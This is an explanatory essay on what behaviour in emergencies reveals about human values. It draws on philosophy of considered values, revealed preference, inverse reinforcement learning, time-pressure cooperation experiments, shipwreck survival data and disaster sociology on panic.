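# What Behavior Observed in Emergencies Reveals About Human Values, and What It Distorts

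## How values are inferred from behavior

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that estimates what people want from their choices, ratings or actions. Developers use it because many goals are hard to write as explicit rules, while examples of people acting on them are easier to find. Those examples could include behavior under threat, under surveillance, in emergencies (sudden, serious danger with little time to act) or in disasters (emergencies that strike a whole community). In all of these settings, an observer sees what someone did and has to infer what that person cares about.

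Suppose a hurricane will reach a coastal town tomorrow night, and officials have told everyone to leave. A woman stays with her two children and elderly father. An observer knows this only because her phone never moved. The family may love the house or doubt the forecast. They may have no car, like many of the people who stayed in New Orleans for Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Or the father may have refused to go, and his daughter would not leave him.

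An observer who asks what the household "wanted" could mean any of four things:

- The act: they stayed.
- The preference among the options then open: given what they could do that afternoon, and knew they could do, they ranked staying above the rest.
- A lasting value, such as attachment to the house or to keeping the family together, which would also shape their choices in other years and in good weather.
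- A considered value: what they would still endorse after thinking it over properly.

Each step down this list takes more evidence than the one before, and it is easy to move from the top to the bottom without noticing. In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen made a similar complaint about economists, who give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, sum up what he thinks should be done and describe what he actually does. Sen wrote that someone with no use for those distinctions "must be a bit of a fool." *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces the passage.

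### Considered values

Considered values are the values a person would endorse if they were informed, calm and free from threat, and had time to reflect. The idea has two philosophical sources, one on moral judgment and the other on a person's own good.

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls tests principles of justice against people's moral judgments, but only those most likely to show our moral capacities without distortion. He excludes judgments we make hesitantly, those from which we stand to gain, and those we make when "upset or frightened" (quoted in Edward 2022, *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarizes the conditions as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly. Fear falls under opportunity, because a frightened person may know enough and mean well but still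 be badly placed to judge. Applied strictly, this would exclude much of what people decide in an emergency such as a storm surge.

But Rawls excludes such judgments only because they are likely to be wrong or self-serving, so there can be exceptions. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, whose objection Edward discusses, point out that a person of color has a strong interest in the judgment that people of color should not receive lesser consideration, yet is justified in relying on it. Their example is about interest, but the same objection seems to apply to fear. A terrified mother who judges that the children should go out of the window first has not judged badly. It seems best to treat Rawls's exclusion as a warning about reliability. A frightened choice may match a considered value, but an observer needs some further reason to think so.

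The other source is a family of theories in which a person's good depends on what he would want if he were better informed. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it survives what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person confronts the desire with the relevant facts, repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable time. If the woman's wish to stay would fade once she had repeatedly pictured the damage six feet of water does to a kitchen, the wish fails Brandt's test.

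In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi separates manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those a person's observed behavior expresses, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or "strong emotions that at the moment greatly hinder rational choice." True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest care in reasoning and a state of mind suited to choosing well. Harsanyi still treats dangerous choices as evidence. If someone risks his life escaping a despotic government to get a university education, Harsanyi takes that as a fairly sure sign that the education matters to him a great deal. Such an escape is presumably planned, unlike most people's actions in a flood. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi adds that informed preferences are theoretical constructs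 that nobody can observe directly. He also rules out "spurious" preferences, which are products of compulsion or self-deception.

Peter Railton's version, from *Moral Realism* (1986), matters most for emergencies because it holds the person's circumstances fixed. Railton imagines giving a person, A, full information and faultless reasoning, which turns him into A+. A+ then considers what he would want his ordinary self to want if he were in A's actual situation. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that the trouble is dehydration and that milk would make it worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie would find them distasteful. In the hurricane case, the test is what the woman would choose for herself given her father, the forecast and the transport she actually has, rather than what she would choose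 on a sunny day with a full tank. So "free from threat" in the definition means that she is not under threat while she reflects, though the situation she reflects on still includes the danger.

Some philosophers doubt that any such idealizing is needed. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) cites Lin as arguing that an account of welfare can do without it. Idealizing is also difficult in practice, as Railton concedes, because informing people, or merely asking them to reflect, can change the preferences one hoped to measure. Still, all the accounts that do idealize agree that what people do can differ from what they would endorse, and that ignorance is one cause, which is enough to make the hurricane record ambiguous.

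### Revealed preference and Sen's objection

In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, economists infer how a person ranks options from what she chooses. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one she bought. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that earlier utility theory started from preferences and derived choices from them, whereas Samuelson's approach starts from choices and treats the preference ordering as a formal description of them. The approach is attractive because observers can see what people buy but can't see their states of mind.

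The inference depends on knowing what else the person "could have afforded." In a shop, an observer can work out from prices and a budget which bundles the shopper turned down. No such list exists for the family in the hurricane, so the observer cannot say which alternatives they turned down by staying.

Sen's objection goes further, since it applies even when the options are known. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, locate its core in a distinction between narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of torture. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy; if you feel no worse off but think it is wrong and are ready to help stop it, that is commitment. The woman in the hurricane might stay because she can't bear the thought of her father alone in the dark, or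 she might expect to feel much better in a shelter but stay because she thinks it wrong to leave him. The act is the same in both cases, but an observer can infer from it which outcome she would find easier to live through only if she acted from sympathy.

Norms also make it hard to infer values from choices. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without appealing to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. For example, a neighbor might decline the last free seat in a car leaving town but take a seat when two are free. From his choices alone, his preference between staying and leaving seems to reverse, but both choices make sense if he follows the rule "don't take the last place."

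Constraints can also change people's preferences. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, draws on Sen's later work to make the point that people may adapt what they want to what they can get. A family that could never afford to evacuate may have stopped wanting to, and would then sincerely tell an interviewer that it prefers to stay.

Choices still provide some evidence of values. The woman may endorse her commitment to her father on reflection, and if so, her staying is a good guide to a considered value, though a poor guide to her comfort. An observer who knows only that she stayed cannot tell whether she would endorse it.

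### Inverse reinforcement learning

In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's actions to infer a reward function that would explain them. The reward function gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes the method as roughly the counterpart of revealed preference and distinguishes two uses for it. One is imitating the person, where a wrong reward function does little harm as long as the learner copies the behavior well. The other is finding out what the person wants, where the reward function itself has to be right. Inferring values from behavior in emergencies is an example of the second use.

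People do not always take the option they like best, so the learner needs a model that tolerates mistakes. The most common one in this field is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational after a formula of the same shape in physics:

```
P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),   summing over every c′ in C
```

Here P(c) is the probability that the person takes option c, and r(c) is the reward of that option. C is the choice set, the options the person could take and knew about at the time, and c′ stands for each of them in turn, including c. The exponential, exp, makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that the person chooses at random when β = 0 and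 always chooses the best option as β grows without limit.

Suppose the household has two options, with r(stay) = 2 and r(leave) = 1. At β = 1, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the probability of staying is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. The probability rises to 95 percent at β = 3, and at β = 0 it is 50 percent regardless of the rewards.

A learner works backwards from choices to rewards. If 73 of 100 similar households stay, it looks for rewards that would make that likely. This gives the product of β and the gap between the rewards for staying and leaving, which here is about 1. If the learner assumes β = 1, the gap is about 1. If it assumes that people in a hurricane choose more erratically and sets β = 0.5, the gap is about 2, which means a preference for staying twice as strong.

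People usually act in sequences, as when the woman fills the bath, moves the photographs upstairs, and rings a cousin. The inference works the same way for a sequence, except that r(c) is replaced by the total reward the person can expect after taking an action, assuming they make the best possible choices from then on.

### What the formula needs besides the act

To get from "they stayed" to a reward, the learner has to supply three further things.

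Inferring values from an act requires knowing what options the person had. If the family had no car and no lift, the set of options C contained only "stay," and the formula reduces to exp(β r(stay)) / exp(β r(stay)), which equals 1 whatever the reward. We therefore can't infer from the act how the family ranked staying against leaving. A learner that wrongly includes "leave" in C will still treat the act as evidence that the family was attached to the house.

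Inferring people's values from their choices requires knowing their beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write the formula with *expected* utility in place of r(c), because people have to guess the outcomes of their choices. In an invented example, leaving is worth 1, staying through a storm that misses the house is worth 3, and being caught in a flood is worth −17. A family that puts the chance of a flood at 5 percent values staying at 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 17 = 2, and at β = 1 it stays with probability 73 percent. A family with identical values that puts the chance at 20 percent values staying at −1, and stays with probability 12 percent. If a learner observes families of the first kind but assumes they all believed an official forecast of 20 percent, it has to value the flood at −2 instead of −17 to explain why 73 percent of them stayed. It therefore misinterprets their doubt about the forecast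 as a weaker aversion to floods.

Finally, the learner needs a model of how the person decides. Skalse and Abate list three standard assumptions: that people choose optimally, that they are noisy-rational, or that they maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping their behavior random. All three are much simpler than the way people decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people deviate systematically from the noisy-rational formula, which allows only for random error. For example, people overweight losses and misjudge very small and very large probabilities. The formula also fails for the neighbor who will not take the last seat. If he declines a single free seat nine times in ten, the formula predicts that adding a second, identical seat raises his chance of taking one to only 18 percent, when in fact he gets straight in. Treating "the last seat" as a different outcome from "a seat" fixes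 this, but only if the learner already has information about the norm. A household also has more than one person choosing. If the father has a veto, the act reflects his ranking, and the woman's may be the reverse.

Skalse and Abate call a learner's model misspecified when it differs from the process that produced the behavior. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, so a bigger sample would not remove the errors it identifies. In the flood example, data from a million households would only fix the estimate more firmly at −2. The learner also cannot determine the correct model from behavior alone. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a preference for simpler models cannot rule out the possibility that a person is acting against his own preferences.

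Anyone inferring values from a record made in a disaster, under coercion or under surveillance therefore needs to check whether it shows the person's options, beliefs and way of deciding as well as the act. The phone that never moved shows none of these. A recording of the woman telling an emergency operator that the road is already under water would show some of her options and beliefs, but not whether she had wanted to leave while the road was dry.

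## The argument that emergencies show what people really value

An emergency might seem to make people's values easier to see. On an ordinary day, the woman in the hurricane town can tell a neighbor that her father matters more to her than anything without having to act on it. When the storm is a day away, she has to act. Benno Torgler, an economist who has studied how people behaved on the Titanic, makes this point in CBS News' *Sink or Swim?*, saying that in extreme situations "people will reveal their true preferences."

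Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. High stakes make a choice costly, so people choose sincerely.
2. Haste leaves no room for calculation or pretence.
3. What remains without calculation and pretence is what the person most deeply values.

If all three claims are true, a learner should trust records of disasters more than records of shopping. But any one of them could be false even if the others are true. For example, someone can choose sincerely while confused, and a choice made in haste may show only a habit.

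### Costly choices

Giving up a seat in a lifeboat is better evidence of what a man values than telling a survey that he would, because the act puts his life at risk. It is hard to see why he would do it unless something mattered to him more than his own safety. Harsanyi's example of the refugee who risks his life for an education relies on the same reasoning.

The noisy-rational model supports the premise too. At β = 1, the hurricane household stayed 73 percent of the time when it preferred staying by a margin of 1. A margin of 5 would raise that to more than 99 percent. So large stakes should make careless mistakes rarer, as long as fear doesn't also make people more erratic. If fear cut β to 0.2, the household would stay only 73 percent of the time even with a margin of 5.

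But a very large stake hides how much a person values everything else. Suppose a shopkeeper smells smoke. He can run, or he can stay five minutes to rescue money a neighbor left with him for safekeeping. The safety he gains by running is worth 20 to him. Protecting the neighbor's money is worth 1 if he is careless and 10 if he is scrupulous. At β = 1, he runs more than 99.99 percent of the time either way. Records of a thousand fires would not distinguish careless shopkeepers from scrupulous ones, though records of an ordinary month of trading might.

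The shopkeeper may not even weigh his neighbor's money. In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist George Loewenstein argued that strong bodily states such as fear, pain and hunger focus a person's attention on relieving them and crowd out other goals. If the shopkeeper never thought of the money, his running does not show that he ranked it below anything.

A choice is also a sacrifice only if the person knows what they might lose. The Titanic's 20 lifeboats had room for about half the people aboard, and *Behavior under Extreme Conditions* (Frey, Savage and Torgler, 2011) notes that some boats left partly empty. A man who stood back from one of those boats may have been giving his life for a stranger, or he may have thought that an enormous ship with its lights on was safer than a rowing boat in the dark.

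### Haste and cooperation in the laboratory

People need time to work out what is in their interest and how they will look to others. The argument is that if they had little enough time, they would act only on impulse. Psychologists have tested this by setting time limits on decisions about money.

The best-known tests are the ten economic-game studies in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012). People who decided faster cooperated more, and forcing people to decide quickly raised their contributions. The paper's explanation is that cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in daily life, but given time, they notice that it does not benefit them in an anonymous game they will play only once.

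In one of these experiments, each member of a group of four received $4 and chose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so each dollar put in returned 50 cents to each member, including the giver. Each member therefore earned the most by giving nothing, even though the group as a whole earned the most if everyone gave everything. Some participants had to decide in under ten seconds, and the rest had to wait at least ten seconds before deciding.

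In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated this experiment with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories, using a protocol that Rand helped design. The result depends almost entirely on which participants are included. The figures below show how much more the hurried group gave than the delayed group, in percentage points of the maximum contribution.

| | Everyone | Only those who kept to the time limits |
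|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (2012) | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Replication (2017) | −0.4 | 10.4 |

In the replication, 66 percent of the hurried group took too long, while only 7.5 percent of the delayed group answered too soon. Rand, Greene and Nowak had excluded such people. Bouwmeester and colleagues objected that this undoes the random assignment, because it removes slow deciders from the hurried group but keeps them in the delayed group. Suppose a third of people decide quickly and give 70 percent, and the rest decide slowly and give 55 percent, whatever the instructions. Both groups then average 60 percent. If the experimenters drop the slow deciders from the hurried group, its average rises to 70 percent, ten points above the delayed group's, even though haste did not change how much anyone gave.

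Counting everyone could also hide a real effect on the people who were in fact hurried, if two thirds of the hurried group did not keep to the time limit. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure* reports that Rand, in a published reply, accepts that the results fit both a real effect and selection bias, and offers further analyses in favor of a real effect.

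The obvious remedy is to ensure that participants answer within the time limit. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) tried to do this in *Is intuition really cooperative?* and reported support for intuitive cooperation. But a larger project by Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, did not find that time pressure increased cooperation. About 94 percent of the hurried participants met a ten-second limit, and the hurried group gave almost exactly as much as those who had to wait. With a five-second limit, the hurried group gave slightly less, 6.2 tokens out of 10 compared with 6.5.

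*Rethinking spontaneous giving* raises a different worry, that people in the earlier designs could think for as long as they liked on the instruction screen before the clock started. It put the time limit on the instructions themselves and found that extreme haste reduced cooperation. *Altruism, fast and slow?* pools 22 experiments with more than 12,000 subjects and finds that promoting intuition has an overall effect on altruism very close to zero.

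Haste on its own seems to change cooperation little, and not reliably in one direction. This is a problem for the argument, because if calculation normally hid people's real concern for others, or their real lack of it, hurrying them should have made a visible difference. A defender could reply, correctly, that five seconds and a few dollars are nothing like a flood, but then these experiments cannot support the premise either.

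Haste also doesn't seem to stop people from pretending. Protzko, Zedelius and Schooler (2019), in *Rushing to Appear Virtuous*, randomly assigned 1,500 Americans to answer a questionnaire quickly or slowly. The questionnaire measures people's tendency to give answers that make them look good, and the hurried group gave more such answers. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* suggests that this may be a by-product of thinking less, rather than an effort to impress. Either way, the hurried answers were no franker. In *Detecting faking-good response style in personality questionnaires with four choice alternatives*, people asked to fake a good impression scored about the same with or without a time limit.

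### Is a fast response more one's own?

Even if haste did remove calculation, the argument would still need the claim that what remains is the person's deepest value. The best case for that claim appeals to character. A nurse who turns back for her patients without stopping to think is drawing on years of looking after people, and with time to reflect she might only have found excuses not to go. Many of us would trust what she did more than a speech about duty as a sign of what she values.

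However, fast responses also depend on things that have little to do with character. Isler, Gächter and colleagues ran two versions of their game with identical payoffs. In the first, each person held ten tokens and could put them into a shared pool. In the second, the tokens started in the pool and each person could take out up to ten. With five seconds to decide, people were 7.2 percentage points more generous in the first version. After a delay, the difference was only 1.3 points. If a fast response showed how much someone cared about the group, where the tokens started should matter less.

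People's intuitive choices also depend on whom they have recently dealt with. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* describes evidence from repeated games that these choices drift toward the behavior of the other players, whether that is cheating or cooperating. So the nurse's reflex may reflect how people behave on her ward as well as what she values. She might endorse a habit she picked up there, but people also pick up habits they would be glad to lose.

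Protzko and colleagues tested more directly whether haste reveals a "true self." They reasoned that if haste brought out people's real goodness, it should do so most among those who believe that people are good deep down. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Under Time Pressure, People Tell Us What We Want to Hear*, these believers gave their most flattering answers when they had plenty of time, while people with less faith in human goodness gave more flattering answers when rushed.

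In an emergency, people are frightened as well as hurried. Loewenstein calls fear, pain, hunger and craving "hot" states, and contrasts them with the "cold" state of someone who feels none of them. A hot state changes what a person wants, often only while it lasts. For example, he cites Jay Christensen-Szalanski's 1984 study of women's preferences about anesthesia in childbirth. A month before giving birth, the women tended to prefer avoiding anesthesia. They wanted pain relief during active labor, but a month after the birth they leaned toward avoiding anesthesia again.

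During labor, the woman knows what the pain is like, and calm people tend to underestimate it. But people in pain or fear also underestimate how differently they will feel once it stops. Loewenstein called both errors the hot-cold empathy gap. Because of these errors, the timing of a wish isn't enough to show whether her real wish is the one she had during labor or the one she had while calm. A considered value would have to hold up after correcting for both errors. A choice made in fear can therefore contribute something that calm reflection lacks, but it can't establish what a person values by itself.

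### The Titanic and the Lusitania

Shipwrecks put people in real danger of death, which no laboratory experiment can do. The Titanic struck an iceberg in April 1912 and took two hours and 40 minutes to sink. Three years later a German submarine torpedoed the Lusitania, which sank in 18 minutes. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, 31 percent of the 2,207 people aboard the Titanic survived, compared with 39 percent of the 1,949 aboard the Lusitania. The two sets of passengers were similar, both ships ran short of usable lifeboats, and both captains ordered women and children first.

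Frey, Savage and Torgler saw this as a natural experiment. According to Time's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, they collected each passenger's age, sex, ticket class and number of relatives aboard, and whether they survived. They then compared groups' chances of survival with those of older third-class passengers. On the Titanic, women, children, people accompanying a child and first-class passengers were more likely to survive than others. On the Lusitania, women had no advantage, first-class passengers fared even worse than third-class ones, and most survivors were between 16 and 35.

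Savage explains in Prairie Public's *Why Didn't Passengers Panic on the Titanic?* (2012) that social norms need time to influence behavior. In an event lasting two and a half hours, he says, "social order will take over," whereas people with less than 17 minutes act on instinct.

This is hard to reconcile with Torgler's remark about true preferences. Two similar groups of people faced death and behaved differently, and the premises about haste and stakes lead to different conclusions about which group's behavior showed what they valued. If haste removes pretence, it was the behavior on the Lusitania, and the men who stood back on the Titanic were only keeping up appearances. But many of those men stood back until they drowned, and if choices that require great sacrifice are sincere, theirs were about as sincere as choices get.

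The comparison also cannot show that time made the difference. It covers more than 4,000 people, but everyone on the same ship had the same amount of time, so it provides only two observations of time's effect. Any other difference between the ships could explain the result equally well. The Lusitania tipped heavily to one side, and Live Science's *Titanic vs. Lusitania* explains that half of its lifeboats then swung too far from the deck to board easily while the other half were difficult to launch, which would have left men fewer usable seats to give up. The Lusitania's passengers had probably also heard what happened on the Titanic, which could have made them quicker to look after themselves.

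Thomas Kolditz, a behavioral scientist at the US Military Academy, suggested to CBS News that leadership was the more likely cause. On this view, the extra hours on the Titanic mattered because they gave officers time to direct the evacuation, whether or not conscience also influenced how people behaved.

### Eighteen shipwrecks

Data from more ships would help to separate these explanations. In *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, Elinder and Erixson (2012) compiled data on 18 disasters from 1852 to 2011, involving over 15,000 people of more than 30 nationalities. They took most of the ships from an almanac's list of notable wrecks, and kept those with at least 100 people aboard where at least 5 percent survived and at least 5 percent died. They excluded the Titanic and the Lusitania from their main analysis, leaving 16 disasters, because the ideas they wanted to test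 came from those two.

On those 16 ships, 17.9 percent of the women survived, compared with 34.6 percent of the men. Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, and children seem to have had the lowest survival rate. Elinder and Erixson also compared men and women on each of the 18 ships. They found that women's survival rate was clearly higher on only two, the Titanic and HMS Birkenhead, which ran aground off South Africa in 1852. It was clearly lower on 11, and there was no clear difference on the other five.

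To test whether time matters, they set the limit for a quick sinking at 30 minutes for a ship with 686 people aboard, the average in their sample. They raised or lowered the limit in proportion to the number aboard, because a crowded ship takes longer to empty. For the Titanic it comes to about 97 minutes, so the Titanic counts as slow and the Lusitania as quick. If norms need time to take effect, women should have fared worse, relative to men, on the quick ships. Instead they fared slightly better, by 0.5 points in one test and 3.2 in another, and both differences could easily be chance.

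Captains' orders seem to have improved women's chances of survival relative to men's, but the evidence is weak. When Elinder and Erixson tested all their hypotheses together, an order to save women and children first was associated with a 9.6-point improvement in women's relative survival. They consider this their most reliable test, and the result gets stronger when they add the Titanic and the Lusitania. However, only three of the 16 ships had such an order, and when they tested it without most of the other factors, the improvement was 1.9 points and could easily be due to chance.

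Still, the pattern fits Kolditz's explanation better than Savage's. The captains of the Titanic and the Birkenhead both gave the order to save women and children first, and the Birkenhead sank quickly. The Lusitania's captain gave it too, without any visible benefit to women, so an order is evidently not enough. If men stood back because of an order, their behavior is partly evidence of obedience. Elinder and Erixson mention reports that officers on the Titanic shot at men who disobeyed.

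### Why a list of survivors is not a list of choices

Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave in life-and-death situations. Their data are weak support for this, because they record who lived and who died rather than what people chose to do. Survival depends on a person's choices, but also on how strong she was, where her cabin was, what other people did and which boats they could launch.

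They allow for some of this. Men are on average stronger and can move faster through tilting corridors, so women would survive at a lower rate if nobody helped anybody. Elinder and Erixson therefore consider a small disadvantage for women ambiguous, but take a large one as evidence that men seldom put women first. However, nobody knows how large the gap would have been without any help. Suppose that on one ship nobody helps, and 35 percent of the men and 18 percent of the women survive. On another, where the route to the boats is harder, 40 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women would have survived without help, but enough men stop to help that the figures become 35 and 18. The survival rates are the same on both ships, even though men helped on only one of them.

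The gap between men's and women's survival can depend on things besides men's values. Elinder and Erixson also found that women's survival rate relative to men's was 7 to 9 percentage points better after the First World War. They suggest that women may have become better able to save themselves, for instance because more of them could swim and their clothes were less restrictive.

They also found that passengers traveling in a group were less likely to survive, possibly because people went looking for each other or refused to leave without each other. The data don't distinguish a father who drowned searching for his daughter from a man who drowned while pushing past her. The crew's advantage is also ambiguous, because crew members knew the ship, often had emergency training and probably heard early how serious things were, and some were needed to row the lifeboats.

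To learn what the men valued, an observer would need to know which of them could have had a place in a boat, which gave one up, and what each expected to happen next.

### Conflicts that ordinary life seldom produces

When an observer does know these things, an emergency can show how a person weighs one value against another, which ordinary life rarely does. On most days, a father can protect both himself and his daughter with the same choices, such as driving carefully and fixing the smoke alarm. An observer could watch him for years and explain everything he did by concern for himself, concern for her, or any mixture of the two. More data of the same kind would not help, because both concerns lead to the same choices.

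Suppose a father has escaped a fire, but his daughter is still upstairs. He believes that going back in has a one-in-ten chance of killing him, and that it will eliminate her one-in-two chance of dying. Let *a* be the value he puts on his own life and *b* the value he puts on hers. If he goes back because of those risks alone, then 0.5*b* is probably greater than 0.1*a*, which means he values her life at more than a fifth of his own.

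This conclusion is surprisingly weak for such a brave act. Nearly everyone who knows him would say that he puts her first, and they are probably right, but they are relying on more than what he did in the fire. The act alone would show that he puts her first only if he went back believing he would be in at least as much danger as she was.

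## Panic and cooperation: what people do in disasters

Since the Second World War, disaster sociologists have gone to the scene and asked people what they did, because a list of survivors cannot show what anyone chose. They report that panic is rare and that people in serious danger mostly help each other. How well this reflects on human values depends a good deal on what they count as panic and where they have looked for it.

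### What counts as panic

In everyday speech, "panic" can mean feeling terrified, running away, or doing something foolish in a hurry. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) finds two main meanings in academic writing. The older one is extreme and groundless fear. The other is flight in which people disregard others and even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon their young children to save themselves. Disaster researchers mostly use the second meaning, so for them fear alone does not count as panic.

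In a hypothetical theater fire, four people try to escape. A woman shakes and cries as she leads her son to the exit. A man runs, pulling his wife along by the sleeve. Another man heads for the door he came in by, which the fire has cut off, and misses a closer exit hidden behind a curtain. The fourth climbs over his own daughter to reach the aisle. Only the fourth panicked in the sociologists' sense, though a witness might say they all did. The woman was afraid, the man with his wife fled, and the third man chose the best exit he knew about. Only the father's act suggests that he put his own survival above someone else's, and even he may not have known whom he was climbing over.

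Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, argues that panic requires an unusual combination of circumstances:

- People perceive a very sudden and direct threat to their lives.
- They are in a confined space.
- They believe they can still escape by their own actions.
- They believe that nobody around them can help.

The third condition excludes people who think they are completely trapped, such as miners behind a collapsed tunnel or the crew of a sunken submarine. They do not panic, because they have nowhere to run.

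Floods and earthquakes seldom meet all four conditions, while a nightclub fire is more likely to. This makes a low overall rate of panic hard to interpret. Suppose the conditions arise in one of 100 equally large disasters, and half the people in that disaster panic. Only one person in 200 panics overall, even though people have a strong tendency to panic when the conditions hold. To test that tendency fairly, researchers have to study confined places where the chance of escape is running out.

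### Bombed cities, floods and the World Trade Center

Most of the evidence comes from larger places. After the Second World War, the United States surveyed samples of people in bombed German and Japanese cities. Clarke (2002) reports in *Panic* that the researchers recorded terror and anguish but little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. The researchers could interview only survivors, who were speaking to representatives of a country that had just defeated theirs.

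Since 1963, the Disaster Research Center, which Quarantelli co-founded, has sent teams to floods, earthquakes, tornadoes and explosions. By 1993 it had completed more than 535 field studies. Quarantelli reports that people usually move toward a disaster site to help rather than flee, and that survivors typically carry out more than 90 percent of rescues. After nearly 700 studies, he told Clarke that he could cite only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic.

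Getting people to leave is usually the harder problem. *Images of Disaster Behavior* (Quarantelli and Dynes, 1971) describes the evacuation before Hurricane Carla in 1961, when more than half a million people left the coasts of Texas and Louisiana. Even so, 35 percent of residents stayed in their own homes, and another 22 percent stayed in their communities, mainly with friends or relatives. People who do leave rarely go alone. When a flood forced a sudden evacuation in Denver in 1965, 92 percent of family members left together.

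That figure is good evidence against panic but weaker evidence of what each person wanted. Quarantelli and Dynes quote an earlier finding from Texas hurricanes that families stay together "even at the cost of overriding dissenting opinions." The daughter who stayed with her father in the earlier hurricane example might have counted as an example of family solidarity whether she agreed with him or had lost the argument.

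The World Trade Center evacuation in 2001 comes closer to the conditions for panic. Clarke notes that almost everyone below the floors where the planes struck survived, and gives much of the credit to an orderly evacuation. One man who watched from the north side estimated that 95 percent of the people around him were completely calm. But he was outside the towers, and the survival rate also depended on the stairs and on how long the buildings stood.

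The number of field studies also makes the evidence look more precise than it is. Quarantelli and Dynes explain that the Disaster Research Center concentrated on emergency organizations, so its hundreds of studies do not each count what individuals did. Clarke concedes that without a full survey of disasters, there is no statistical evidence that panic is rare. In *Social movements and collective behavior* (2023), da Costa, Páez and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier reviews and found that the research contradicts the idea of mass panic after catastrophes, but that systematic studies of collective behavior are lacking.

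Reports of mass panic have often turned out to be wrong when someone checked them. After a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictional nuclear accident, other media reported widespread panic and flight. Quarantelli recounts that when researchers surveyed the audience, they found that fewer than 10 percent had believed the broadcast, fewer than 1 percent had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

### The Beverly Hills Supper Club

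On May 28, 1977, a fire started in a small, unoccupied room of the Beverly Hills Supper Club, a large restaurant and nightclub in Southgate, Kentucky. At least 2,400 people were in the building, about half of them in the Cabaret Room at the opposite end from the fire. The club had no sprinklers and no fire alarm. Staff tried to fight the fire before warning anyone. At 9:06 p.m., a busboy interrupted the opening act and told the audience to leave. Smoke and flames filled the room about four minutes later. The fire killed 165 people, nearly all of whom had been in the Cabaret Room.

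This fire comes close to testing for panic in a way that floods and hurricanes cannot, because the danger came suddenly, the room was crowded, and people could still get out for a few minutes. Clarke, drawing on research by the sociologist Norris Johnson, writes that people lined up calmly at the two side exits. When smoke and fire entered, some screamed, some pushed, and some jumped over tables and chairs. But they did not hit the people in front of them with chairs or overpower weaker people.

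In *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order*, Johnson (1987) considered both panic and what he called unregulated competition as explanations for selfish behavior. In unregulated competition, people turn on each other without losing their reason, because they come to believe everyone is competing. He found that the police records supported neither explanation.

*1977 — May 28, Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire, Southgate, Kentucky* compiles the findings of official bodies that disagreed about what had happened. The governor's task force blamed substandard wiring, flammable materials, overcrowding, too few exits and poor inspection. Joseph Swartz, who analyzed 630 police interviews and 1,117 questionnaires for the National Fire Protection Association, recommended that fire reports drop the word "panic" and describe what people did. In August 1978, however, a grand jury blamed the deaths on the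 victims' "panic" and found that neither criminal negligence nor structural problems were responsible.

The grand jury's own account fits that verdict poorly, because it noted that patrons in the Cabaret Room "failed to react and remained seated" after the warning. Young (2024) reports in *Where the Smoke Was Coming From* that some people thought the busboy's announcement was part of the comedy show. Swartz found that staff and patrons underestimated the danger in almost every case. More people would probably have survived if fear had been more widespread at 9:06.

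But the final minutes are harder to classify. Under Clarke's strict standard, someone could push, scream and leap over furniture without panicking, as long as they did not sacrifice the people around them. Suppose that 1,000 people leave a burning hall. All of them are frightened, 100 push or climb over furniture, and 10 knowingly trample someone. The rate of "panic" in this same crowd is 100 percent if the word means fear, 10 percent if it means disorderly flight, and 1 percent if it means flight at the expense of others.

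Quarantelli's fourth condition for panic, that people believe nobody around them can help, adds to the problem. Crowds in which people help each other will seldom meet this condition, so the claim that people who are helping each other do not panic becomes close to true by definition. Observers do better to record pushing, waiting and helping separately, as Swartz recommended.

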